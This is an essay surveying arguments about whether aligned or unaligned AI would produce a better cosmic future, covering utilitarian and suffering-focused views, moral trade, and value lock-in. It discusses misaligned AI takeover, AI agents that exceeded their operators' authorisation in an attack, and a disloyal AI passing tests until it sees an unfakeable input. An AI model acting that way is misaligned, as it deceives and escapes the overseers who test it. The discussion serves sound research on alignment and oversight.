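Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and future of AI, goes further than Christiano. He argues that a utilitarian who wants as much happiness or satisfaction as possible, in any kind of mind, has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI to unaligned AI. Alignment makes an AI share human preferences, but such a utilitarian doesn't care whose preferences are satisfied, and would value alignment only if it led to more minds or happier ones.

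Barnett disputes the usual reasons for thinking that it would. Against the claim that unaligned AIs would feel nothing, he points out that many people believe both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice, in such different nervous systems, it is probably not a rare accident. The leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mind is conscious when it makes some of its information available to all its parts at once, which a computer could also do.

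Soares would presumably question the evidence from octopuses, because people infer octopus consciousness from behaviour, and he rejects that inference. Even if consciousness did evolve twice, both cases involve animals with bodies to protect. Barnett thinks AIs that learn to act in complex physical environments would face similar pressures. Neither argument settles whether AIs would be conscious. Asking them won't settle it either, because a system trained on billions of pages of human writing can describe an inner life fluently whether or not it has one.

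He also doubts that an unaligned AI's goals would be as strange as squiggles. Developers train today's models largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. An AI could absorb many of these ideas and still differ from humans on important points. Its goals might also matter less than its satisfaction in reaching them. Barnett thinks a person's desire for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but the AI might enjoy getting the paperclip, as the person enjoys getting the watch.

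This is a real weakness in the older argument, which was based on systems that learn by playing games. But an AI can understand what people value without valuing it, as Barnett accepts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a company whose models learn from human text, yet they went beyond what their operators had authorised. An attack on one company is very little evidence of what such a system would do with a galaxy. The crucial question is still how much of an AI's final goals comes from human writing and how much from later training that rewards success at tasks. The more that comes from human writing, the weaker Soares's contrast between trained and evolved minds is.

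Barnett's third argument lowers the estimate of how good a future under humans would be, rather than raising the estimate for AI. Few humans are utilitarians. Most people want comfort for themselves and their families, they prefer to leave wild places alone, and the conscious creatures they create in the largest numbers are animals raised for food. He expects people with an aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on their own consumption. A small human population might then be enormously rich, whereas unaligned AIs might have created a far larger population with less wealth each. The alignment Barnett describes is much less demanding than the kind Soares has in mind, which serves what humanity would want on reflection.

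Critics replied that most of the value would come from deliberate efforts to create good lives, rather than from ordinary consumption. Such efforts can produce far more value from a given amount of computing than arises as a side effect of making goods. If they were a thousand times as effective, spending 1 per cent of all resources on them would produce about ten times as much value as the other 99 per cent. The comparison would then depend on which controller was more likely to devote that 1 per cent to good lives, and at least some humans want to.

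One critic made this precise with a toy model. It has a million possible sets of values that all use human moral concepts, and one of them is utilitarianism. Humans hold a thousand of these sets, including utilitarianism, and an aligned AI gives each of the thousand equal weight, so utilitarianism gets a thousandth of the resources. An unaligned AI holds a random selection from the million. Utilitarianism then gets a millionth on average, whatever the size of the selection, because a larger selection is more likely to include it but gives it a smaller share. By a utilitarian's standard, the aligned AI is therefore a thousand times as good.

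The factor of a thousand comes from assuming that the AI's values are a random draw. If there is a 10 per cent chance that training on human writing passes on the full thousandfold advantage of human values, the expected share rises to about one in ten thousand, and the unaligned AI is a tenth as good as humans instead of a thousandth. Barnett also pointed out that the argument seems to count against future generations of humans, since people today don't know their values either. Utilitarianism barely existed as a movement 500 years ago and could disappear again. The critic answered that he worries about this too, but less, because he shares much more background with future people than with an AI.

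Another commenter argued that even an undecided utilitarian should support alignment, since humans who keep control can still hand the universe to AIs later if that turns out to be best. Barnett replied that this option is valuable only if humans would choose well, which he questions.

He thinks work on alignment is clearly valuable for people who care chiefly about those alive today or about the survival of the human species, because an AI that shares human preferences will try to keep humans alive. But he claims that the argument from billions of galaxies adds much less to the case for it than its supporters suppose.

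### Views that put suffering first

For someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering, an empty galaxy is close to the best result, and 90 per cent of Soares's misaligned AI futures are almost as good as that. But Soares gives a misaligned AI practically no chance of producing a future worse than an empty galaxy, and many people focused on preventing suffering doubt this. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) warns that a rogue AI would colonise the galaxy and might not care about the suffering of less powerful creatures.

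Such an AI could cause suffering without being cruel. It might build vast numbers of simpler minds to run its mines, factories and probes, and these minds would need some way of learning to avoid damage. Pain does this in a wide range of animals, which suggests it may be an easy solution to find. Humans have some sympathy for creatures that suffer in their service, because they evolved among others whose goodwill they needed. An AI that ruled alone wouldn't have needed anyone's goodwill, and if pain made its workers slightly more efficient, it would have no reason to spare them.

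How likely worker programs are to suffer depends on how simple a conscious mind can be. If suffering requires an elaborate model of oneself, most of them would not suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, the number suffering could be enormous. Even a small share of resources spent running them would matter, since one millionth of the resources of 20 billion galaxies equals those of 20,000 galaxies. But an intelligent worker that can foresee damage may not need pain to avoid it, and people mostly pursue difficult goals without hurting themselves.

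The same worry applies to humans. They already keep billions of animals in factory farms, and because they value wild nature, they might spread it to other planets, along with the hunger, disease and predation wild animals endure. A civilisation's workers may also have more experiences in total than its consumers, because production makes further production possible while consumption uses up resources. If fear or stress made digital workers more productive, humans with an AI that did exactly what they asked might create huge numbers of frightened or stressed workers. An AI trained to care only about humans would not object to this.

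Such people therefore have a strong reason to care what "aligned" means. If humanity would, on reflection, refuse comforts that depend on suffering, an AI that followed those wishes might be the best safeguard, since it could also protect other creatures from aliens like the Babyeaters. If the AI instead served people's present wishes, human expansion could be worse than no expansion.

They may also fear a nearly aligned AI more than one with a goal unrelated to people, such as making squiggles, because the latter would have no reason to keep humans in any condition. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's argument suggested that an AI devoted to preserving the human species, with no interest in health or happiness, would be much worse than extinction in a nuclear war. Another replied that preserving humans would take the fewest resources if the AI kept them unconscious in sealed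 containers across the galaxies, since miserable people might try to kill themselves.

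## Whether alignment alone would secure a good future

Soares expects an aligned superintelligence to produce a superb future because he defines alignment as aiming the AI at what humans would ideally want. An AI company that claimed to have solved alignment would probably mean something weaker, that its system did what its operators told it to. That guarantees only that the operators get what they ask for, even if they ask for something of little value, such as statues of their founder across a thousand galaxies.

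Many people believe that solving alignment would lead straight to utopia, a view that *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* calls extremely simplified. This belief confuses two meanings of alignment. If an AI is aligned in the sense that it obeys, someone still has to decide how to use the galaxies.

Even well-meaning operators may struggle to give good instructions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it were willing to obey. If ants could give us orders, they might ask for more sugar, but they couldn't tell us how to run a continent for them. Operators may also have selfish motives. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares sees an enormous moral hazard, because the people who build a superintelligence could steer the future towards their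 own wishes.

### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill splits the value of the future into two factors:

*expected value = chance of surviving × value of the future if humanity survives*

Surviving means avoiding a nearly worthless future this century, whether through extinction or permanent loss of control to a misaligned AI. MacAskill calls the second factor "flourishing" and measures it against the best future humanity could realistically achieve, one in the top 0.01 per cent of possible outcomes. An obedient AI helps with survival, while an AI aligned in Soares's sense would secure both survival and flourishing.

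The scores come from comparing futures with gambles. A future scores 50 per cent if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. So anyone who gives a happy, peaceful world only 10 per cent must be willing to swap it for an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would refuse that swap, so to be consistent they should give the happy world a much higher score.

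| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making the surviving future the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90 points |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points |
| 10% | 95% | 86 points | 0.5 points |

The first three rows use MacAskill's numbers, and the first is close to his own view. On that view, raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival. The last row represents someone who expects a takeover but thinks humanity would do superbly without one, so preventing the takeover is nearly all that matters to them.

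The table compares complete solutions, and nobody knows how to achieve either. MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving flourishing as the strongest objection to his argument, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. But he thinks a world that needs rescuing from catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, and so would have a worse future than a world that was never in danger.

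### How one mistake could cost most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that a future can look wonderful to the people living in it and still lose most of its possible value. They point out that whole societies once accepted slavery and the subjugation of women, often without seeing anything wrong. Today, tens of billions of farm animals live in misery. A religious believer may instead see catastrophe in the spread of atheism, and an opponent of abortion may see it in the more than 70 million abortions a year. On most moral views, the world has already lost a large part of its potential.

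Moorhouse and MacAskill then imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or nearby, all happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. An obedient AI could plausibly deliver this, since it is roughly what most people would ask for.

A future with aligned AI could still fall far short of the best one. If distant galaxies could hold flourishing lives, a society that stayed at home would leave them empty and never notice the loss. People might own digital minds and give them much worse lives than they could have had. If those minds were given the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and control society, which anyone who thinks human values are especially important would consider a disaster. People might also fill the galaxies with minds in constant bliss that have no friends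 and know nothing. That would be a wonderful outcome if only pleasure matters, but an enormous waste if friendship and knowledge matter too.

Often no cautious option would satisfy everyone. For example, keeping the galaxies as a nature reserve is the best outcome on some environmentalist views but close to worthless on a utilitarian one. Soares made a similar argument about aliens, and Moorhouse and MacAskill apply it to humans who have kept control.

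To show how such errors combine, they suppose that the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is:

*½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent*

A future that is better than three quarters of the others scores only 3.4 per cent, while one that is better than 99.9 per cent of them scores 48 per cent. On the same assumptions, about one future in 1,300 scores above 50 per cent.

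Five is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many factors there are. The result also depends on the factors being independent. If a single quality, such as a society's willingness to think carefully, gave all five factors the same score, the average would rise to 17 per cent and about one future in eight would score above a half. If a society averaged 0.9 on each of five independent factors, its expected score would be 59 per cent. The multiplication shows that a society has to do well on every factor, but not how likely a careful society with good advice is to do so.

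### If value levels off

How narrow the target is depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, doubling the resources put to the same use doubles their value, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value possible.

Filling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. In one survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could feel. But if a few kinds of experience are many times better than the rest, a civilisation that never finds them, or doesn't want them, misses most of the possible value.

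Other people think that value levels off. Suppose that *x* star systems full of good lives are worth:

*value = x / (x + 1)*

One star system then provides half of the possible value, and nine provide 90 per cent. The remaining 10²² or so stars within reach add only the last 10 per cent. Many futures are therefore nearly as good as the best, and an obedient AI that built a common-sense utopia around a few stars would achieve most of the possible value.

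Moorhouse and MacAskill think that few plausible views work like this. If what levels off is the value of the whole universe, including aliens too far away ever to meet, humanity adds only a tiny amount to a vast total. The curve is practically straight over so small a range, so the view is effectively linear again. To avoid this, the limit has to apply to what humanity itself adds.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask how such a view should treat suffering. One way is to score good and bad things on separate curves and subtract the results. A universe of flourishing star systems with a single miserable one then scores 1 − ½ = ½, so a future has to be almost free of suffering to count as great. The other way is to subtract the bad from the good first and then apply a single curve. The same universe then keeps nearly its full score, which makes a great future easy to reach. But this method has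 a consequence they find hard to believe. A million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally strong misery score zero together, and adding one happy star system lifts the total to half of the maximum.

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that anyone who holds the linear view should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Many people will find this at least as hard to believe as the sudden jump in score. Someone who finds the gamble worse can reasonably go on thinking that value levels off.

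Splitting one's confidence between the views doesn't settle the matter. In one of their examples, a common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two views with an upper limit on value. The plain average is 0.53, which would make it a mostly great future. They reject plain averaging because it assumes that the same amount is at stake on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under plain averaging, that discovery would have cut the linear view's weight by a factor of a billion, even though the discovery implied there was more to gain. The methods they find more plausible give the linear view more weight, though they don't claim to have solved the problem.

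### Whether reflection would bring people together

People can achieve an unlikely outcome if they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, asks whether people would aim for the best future in the same way. Most people with power would have to reach the same, correct moral view and act on it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts thought that even a dictator would probably do so under good conditions.

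Forethought doubts that alignment alone would secure a good future. People today agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who want bliss and people who want achievement will start building very different minds. Differences in values that have little effect now may therefore have large effects later.

Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. People judge it by modern values, so history seems to have moved in the right direction. Much of that progress also happened because mistreated groups fought for change. Animals such as chickens can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

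Forethought's main argument doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view may be so alien that people who learned it wouldn't want to follow it. If there aren't, there is no reason to expect people who start with different values to end up with exactly the same ones. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces the most of them, so each might regard the galaxies the other controls as mostly wasted.

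Soares is more hopeful. A participant in the discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* quotes his claim that it shouldn't matter who aligns the AI, because reflection should lead to the same place whoever begins it. A critic called this "literally false". A defender replied that a Catholic and a hedonist might end up agreeing, because Catholicism is false and wouldn't survive enough reflection. That argument works for disagreements that rest on factual mistakes. Forethought accepts that many do but expects others to remain once those mistakes are corrected, though nobody has been able to test this.

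The dispute affects how much depends on alignment. Human control matters most if humans would converge with one another on reflection but AIs and aliens would not. Many people assume this, but Forethought finds it less plausible than either broad convergence or none. If very few futures come close to the best one, shared human nature is too weak a guide to lead everyone there. That would take something stronger, such as arguments that convince any intelligent being, and those might convince a misaligned AI too. If nothing that strong exists, other people's ideal futures may be nearly as worthless by your standards as the AI's. Either way, it matters less whether humans or AIs are in control. But this doesn't follow if most human ideas of a good future are close enough to the best, because shared human nature may then be enough.

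### Moral trade

A commenter in *Moral realism*, a forum discussion, points out that people whose values never converge could still each get most of what they value, or close to it, through trade and compromise. In a moral trade, parties with different values each give way where they lose little and the other side gains a lot. *Moral trade*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals, and Paul, who cares more about poverty. If Paul stops eating meat and Greg gives money to anti-poverty charities, both think the world has improved.

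Two factions could do the same with galaxies. Suppose the homebodies get 90 of their 100 points from controlling the Milky Way and 10 from all the other galaxies, while the expanders spread their 100 points evenly across all 20 billion galaxies. If each faction controls half of every galaxy, each scores 50. If the homebodies take the whole Milky Way and the expanders take the rest, the homebodies score 90 and the expanders almost exactly 100.

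Their starting shares also matter. If the expanders begin with only 1 per cent of everything, they can offer only their 1 per cent of the Milky Way, which is worth 0.9 points to the homebodies. The homebodies would give up at most 9 per cent of the distant galaxies for it. The expanders could therefore increase their share of those galaxies tenfold and still miss 90 per cent of what they want. If the homebodies cared nothing for distant galaxies, the expanders could get all of them in exchange for very little.

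Factions can also share the same resources. People who want bliss and people who want wisdom might agree to create minds that have both. But two sects that want every galaxy for the worship of different gods have little to offer each other, even though their values look alike. In general, trade is least promising between people who value all galaxies equally but want very different things done with them.

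Wealth could make such people more common. Once people have everything they want nearby, their remaining wishes may have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. Becoming rich also doesn't reliably make people care more about the common good. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without shrinking them, but that they give away about $50 billion. A bargain might therefore work better if people make it before they become that rich.

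Forethought sets several further conditions. People who hold the right moral view and would act on it need at least about a millionth of the power. Power can't rest with a handful of people, because they might all hold mistaken views. The parties need contracts they can rely on, which superintelligent AI might help to provide. The majority must not ban what minorities value most, and people must not carry out threats to destroy what others care about. If all these conditions hold, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly great future on views where value levels off, but probably not on linear ones.

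An obedient AI doesn't by itself create the conditions for compromise. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups competing for power may do better by compromising than by fighting for everything, and he called for stronger institutions to make compromise possible. He was writing partly for people who want to reduce suffering, a small group that would probably get nothing in a winner-takes-all contest.

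In an earlier book, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the future would be less than 1 per cent as good as it could be. These arguments for trade and convergence raised his estimate to close to 10 per cent, and after studying them further he settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

### Whether a superintelligence would correct the mistakes

One reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2026) concedes that "humanity forever" views, which are less open to changes in values, are coherent and "not totally doomed". Someone who mainly wants humanity to continue as it is would get most of what they want from an AI that kept humans safe and in charge.

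The percentages can also mislead, according to the reply. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may be less bleak than it sounds, because today's world with all the pain and harm removed might score no higher. According to another reply, in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the work is exploratory and it is still unclear how much anyone can do about the problem.

A more direct objection is that an aligned superintelligence would find humanity's moral mistakes and help correct them. The defender of Soares in *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that nobody has to commit to a moral theory now, because an AI that pursued what people would want on reflection could investigate first. This is a good answer to worries about particular mistakes, since an AI that reasoned about ethics better than any philosopher would probably notice if digital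 minds were suffering.

Forethought agrees that AI will probably surpass humans at ethical reasoning, and imagines each person running billions of simulations of what they would think after millions of years of reflection. But people would also have to act on the results. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that endless reflection would convince them to spend the money on a stranger. The owners of an obedient AI could likewise ignore its moral advice or never ask for it.

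An AI aligned in Soares's sense would act on the results of reflection whether or not its operators liked them. But someone has to decide to build that kind of AI instead of an obedient one, and to choose whose wishes it starts from and how it should extend them. People who would lose power as a result have a reason to refuse.

MacAskill suggests aiming first for what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society could reach a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future is. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions. An obedient AI could help society reach this state, but it could equally help a dictator prevent it.

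## Whether values could be fixed for millions of years

A dictator who used an obedient AI to prevent viatopia would shape the cosmic future only if his values lasted. If they faded after ten thousand years, probes launched during his reign would have travelled less than half a per cent of the way to Andromeda, and other values would prevail in almost all the galaxies. Good values and the goals of a misaligned AI would also have to last to shape the cosmic future. How much alignment matters to that future therefore depends partly on whether anyone can make values last.

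### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define value lock-in as follows. Before some event, powerful actors might end up with many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside that set. Permanent lock-in lasts as long as the civilisation does, but the term also covers lock-in that lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

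Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who counts as able to make a change. For example, if an AI's makers designed it never to want to repeal a law it guards, the law won't change, even though the AI could repeal it.

Value lock-in is different from stagnation. A civilisation could keep inventing things and settling new galaxies for a billion years while everyone in power worked towards the same ends. A farming society might stay the same for ten thousand years without locking in its values, because its next conqueror could have different ones.

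Values could be locked in without a lasting regime, since they could outlive every government that held them. Conversely, one dynasty could hold the throne for a million years while its beliefs drifted from piety to hedonism and back. Forethought considers the persistence of values much more important than that of any ruler or regime.

Locking in a procedure for changing values doesn't always lock in the values themselves. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to protect an institution from every source of change except those it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. Its values remain open if nobody can tell where the votes will lead, but not if the rules allow only one party to stand. MacAskill favours a procedure that leaves values open. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* reports that he compares this to the convention that wrote the US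 Constitution, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment.

The definition also has to cover societies that keep changing, which a definition requiring an unchanging state would miss. Imagine a federation in which two parties swap power every few years for ever. Laws, borders and fashions change, but both parties agree that digital minds are property, and nobody who disagrees ever gains power. Suppose that a hundred sets of values each had a 1 per cent chance of prevailing before the federation formed, and that only three of them ever hold power afterwards. An observer can't predict who will govern in a million years, but can rule out 97 of the hundred sets of values. The federation's values are therefore locked in, even though its politics keep changing.

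If sixty of the hundred remained possible, the definition wouldn't give a clear answer, because it sets no threshold for how much the set must shrink. Finnveden and colleagues also concede that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the views of people who have reflected for so long that they are unlikely to change their minds.

### Storing values without loss

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in will become feasible, but mostly leave aside how likely it is. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It doesn't have to be superintelligent. They argue that an institution could then preserve a detailed specification of its values, build AI systems that competently pursue those values, and stop anyone or anything from disrupting the institution.

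Past rulers and prophets could leave behind little more than written instructions. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to work out what they would have said about gene editing. An institution with AGI could store a mind that understands its values and can answer questions about them. That mind might be an emulation (a working computer copy of a human brain) or a new AI that had spent years discussing borderline cases with the institution's founders.

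The stored mind would be a very long string of bits, and computer memory occasionally flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest remedy is to store several copies of each bit and use the majority value. In a reply to a reader, Finnveden calculated how many copies this would take. At an error rate typical of ordinary memory, a single bit has only a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a billion years. If the machine keeps three copies and resets them to the majority value every day, an error persists only when two copies flip on the same day. That would still leave more than a million errors in a petabyte (a million gigabytes). With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact.

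An earthquake or a careless engineer could still destroy all five copies if they were in one building, so the institution would keep complete backups in different places. Finnveden assumes that each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its backup on any given day, and that somebody replaces a lost one within a day. The institution then loses everything only if every site fails on the same day:

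*chance of total loss per day = 0.001ⁿ, for n sites*

| Sites | Chance that all fail on a given day | Chance of total loss in a million years | Chance of total loss in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | practically certain | practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 31% | practically certain |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 0.04% | 31% |
| 5 | 1 in a million billion | 0.00004% | 0.04% |

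Each added site makes loss on a given day a thousand times less likely. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites would take up 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but a small one for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. The scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply power and replace worn-out hardware, since no code can recover data from a disk that has lost its magnetism.

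Running a stored mind introduces further errors, which can build up from one step to the next. The machines can prevent this by doing each part of the calculation several times and passing on the most common answer. The hardware needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps doubles the hardware.

All these figures assume that failures are independent. Suppose there is also a one in a million chance each year of an event that destroys every site at once. The sites will then last a million years on average, whether there are five or five hundred.

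Finnveden and colleagues reply that few natural events could destroy everything at once. At Ord's figure for natural risk, one in 10,000 per century, a civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, so the argument requires machines to be much hardier than people, which they probably would be. Large asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years. Machines could run on nuclear power in the meantime, and biological pandemics wouldn't affect them.

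A flaw in the software is more worrying, because every backup contains it. Among threats from hostile actors, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since some attacks that couldn't cause worldwide damage in a divided world might do so under a centralised power. An institution could guard against this by running several different designs, but it would then have to align each of them.

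### Keeping the systems loyal

Perfect storage preserves whatever goals an AI has, including the wrong ones. People who want to lock in their own values therefore need to know how to align an AI with them. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the alignment problem would be enough. The AI needn't be smarter than humans. It could run slowly and be expensive to check, because an institution with no serious rivals could ban faster systems that it trusted less. Its values could also differ slightly from those of its makers, who might prefer an AI that mostly shares their values and never has to hand over power to many generations of heirs who each share those values imperfectly.

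Finnveden and colleagues think this version of the alignment problem can probably be solved with enough time and effort. But governments could use the same methods to give AI almost any goals, humane or cruel, so progress in alignment makes both good and bad lock-in more feasible.

An AI that starts out aligned might not stay that way. To be useful, it has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's might be too. In that case, its goals wouldn't be in a separate file that could be protected from changes while it learned.

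In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) argues that immortality is far from enough to make values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AI would keep its values in a separate module.

Finnveden and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such a module. A ministry can restore an AI to an earlier state as often as it likes, which it can't do with a civil servant. Systems that have learned a great deal could do the work while fresher copies checked them. For example, an AI researcher might think about a problem for years, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve every new design. If drift were random, a majority vote among systems with slightly different histories would remove most of it. Firms and nations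 have never had these options, so their record is weaker evidence than it seems about whether values could be fixed.

The institution could also test its AIs in simulated emergencies. The testers would be at least as competent as the AIs, so they should notice anything that might reveal the test. But a disloyal AI could behave well until it saw something nobody can fake, such as the prime factors of a number too large to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI closely whenever it receives such an input, and reading its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to spend enough could eventually build AI transparent enough for this.

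Even a loyal AI may not know what its values require in a world its makers never imagined. It has to learn about a new situation before it can judge it, and what it learns may change its values. It can be unclear whether a changed judgement is drift or a reasonable response to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues propose three signs of drift. The plainest is that what the AI wants now contradicts the original AI's stated values so clearly that any sensible listener would see it. The second is that an earlier version of the AI, given a fair summary of the new judgement, is confident that the judgement breaks a rule the AI never wanted broken. The third is that the judgement depends on something that shouldn't matter by the AI's own standards, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

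If the disagreements persisted, the institution could choose an option that was far from ideal but certainly not disastrous, and keep its systems away from whatever argument had caused the disagreements. At the extreme, it could stop all technological progress so that no new situations arose, or forbid philosophy so that even values that would not withstand reflection could survive.

However, an institution that stopped technological progress too early might never leave Earth, and then it would not outlast the planet. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that reflection might lead all sufficiently curious institutions to similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. If so, an institution could keep other values only by refusing to pursue certain questions. The dispute between Forethought and Soares over whether reflection makes people's values converge therefore bears on which values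 could last, as well as how good they would be.

### A constitution enforced by AI

Forethought describes how a dominant power could combine these methods to enforce a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the document and aim to enforce it. The AI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AI. The state would keep copies of the trained system in several places and reload the original to check whether later systems still had the same goals. Forethought compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, who helped frame the US Constitution, to ask what it means.

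Suppose the constitution bans owning any mind that can suffer. Five thousand years later, engineers build minds that merge and split many times a day, and companies lease out the fragments. The AI in charge, which has been learning all that time, rules that a fragment isn't a mind. To check this ruling, the state loads seven copies of the original system and gives each a different account of the technology, with the arguments in a different order. If six call the practice ownership, the companies have to stop, and engineers restore the AI in charge to an earlier state. If the copies split four to three, the state can suspend the leases until it understands the matter better.

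If each of the seven copies has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging the case, and they make mistakes independently, a majority gets it wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time. But all seven had the same training. If it left them unable to recognise suffering in an unfamiliar kind of mind, they will all make the same mistake, and adding more copies would not help. Whoever writes the accounts could also influence the result. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting some copies comment on how to inform the others, which they expect to reduce the arbitrariness, though not necessarily eliminate it.

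The system would also preserve its authors' omissions. If they gave no thought to animals, the original AI might report a million years later that animals have no protection. An amendment clause would let citizens correct this, but it would also let them repeal the ban on owning minds. The authors would have to weigh the risk of such changes against the risk of making their own mistakes permanent.

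Forethought adds that two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way. Each would need to verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require people to understand how such systems work internally far better than they do now. Such a treaty could lock in some values without a world government.

### What brought earlier regimes down

The third step is to prevent disruption. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of loyal AI systems, and wants to stay in control. They ask whether the things that ended earlier regimes could end this one.

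Foreign powers have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreigners to fear. AI wouldn't create such a government by itself. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. Aliens would remain a threat, since they might be just as powerful when the two civilisations met.

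Ageing and death force every regime to find successors, who may hold different views. An AI doesn't age, and medicine might stop humans from ageing too. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human brain might quarrel because each pursues its own happiness, and that copies of Stalin might be unusually prone to coups. An AI designed to care only about the regime's goal would avoid this problem.

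Immortality might do less to fix values than people expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Immortal rulers could also change their minds, unless they used future technology to fix their own beliefs.

New technology has often favoured new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. These upheavals would end once a civilisation had made every important invention. They might end sooner under a dominant institution, because a weak faction could win only if a new invention gave it an enormous advantage. Alignment would also loosen the link between values and success. If AI systems with any goal are equally good at fighting and making money, no set of values wins just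 because the people who hold it are better soldiers or merchants. The period before all this is in place is dangerous because a single discovery could still overturn the balance of power.

Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. Loyal machines would do neither, so rebels would have to defeat the state without inside help. The state could also afford to watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so having one AI watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year.

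Surveillance on this scale might be unnecessary. The state would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into unclaimed space, and it could still let people vote. A disloyal AI might be harder to watch than a human. If that AI were much more capable than its watchers, they might not understand what it was doing, so the state might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

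Competition would remain wherever no single institution was dominant. Holden Karnofsky, who has written a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that societies might go on competing and so prevent lock-in, even though advanced technology could greatly reduce the influence of ageing, population change and natural events. He also calls his earlier case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

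### How long it could last

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less sure about the middle step, in which AI systems must acquire and keep the right goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every source of drift.

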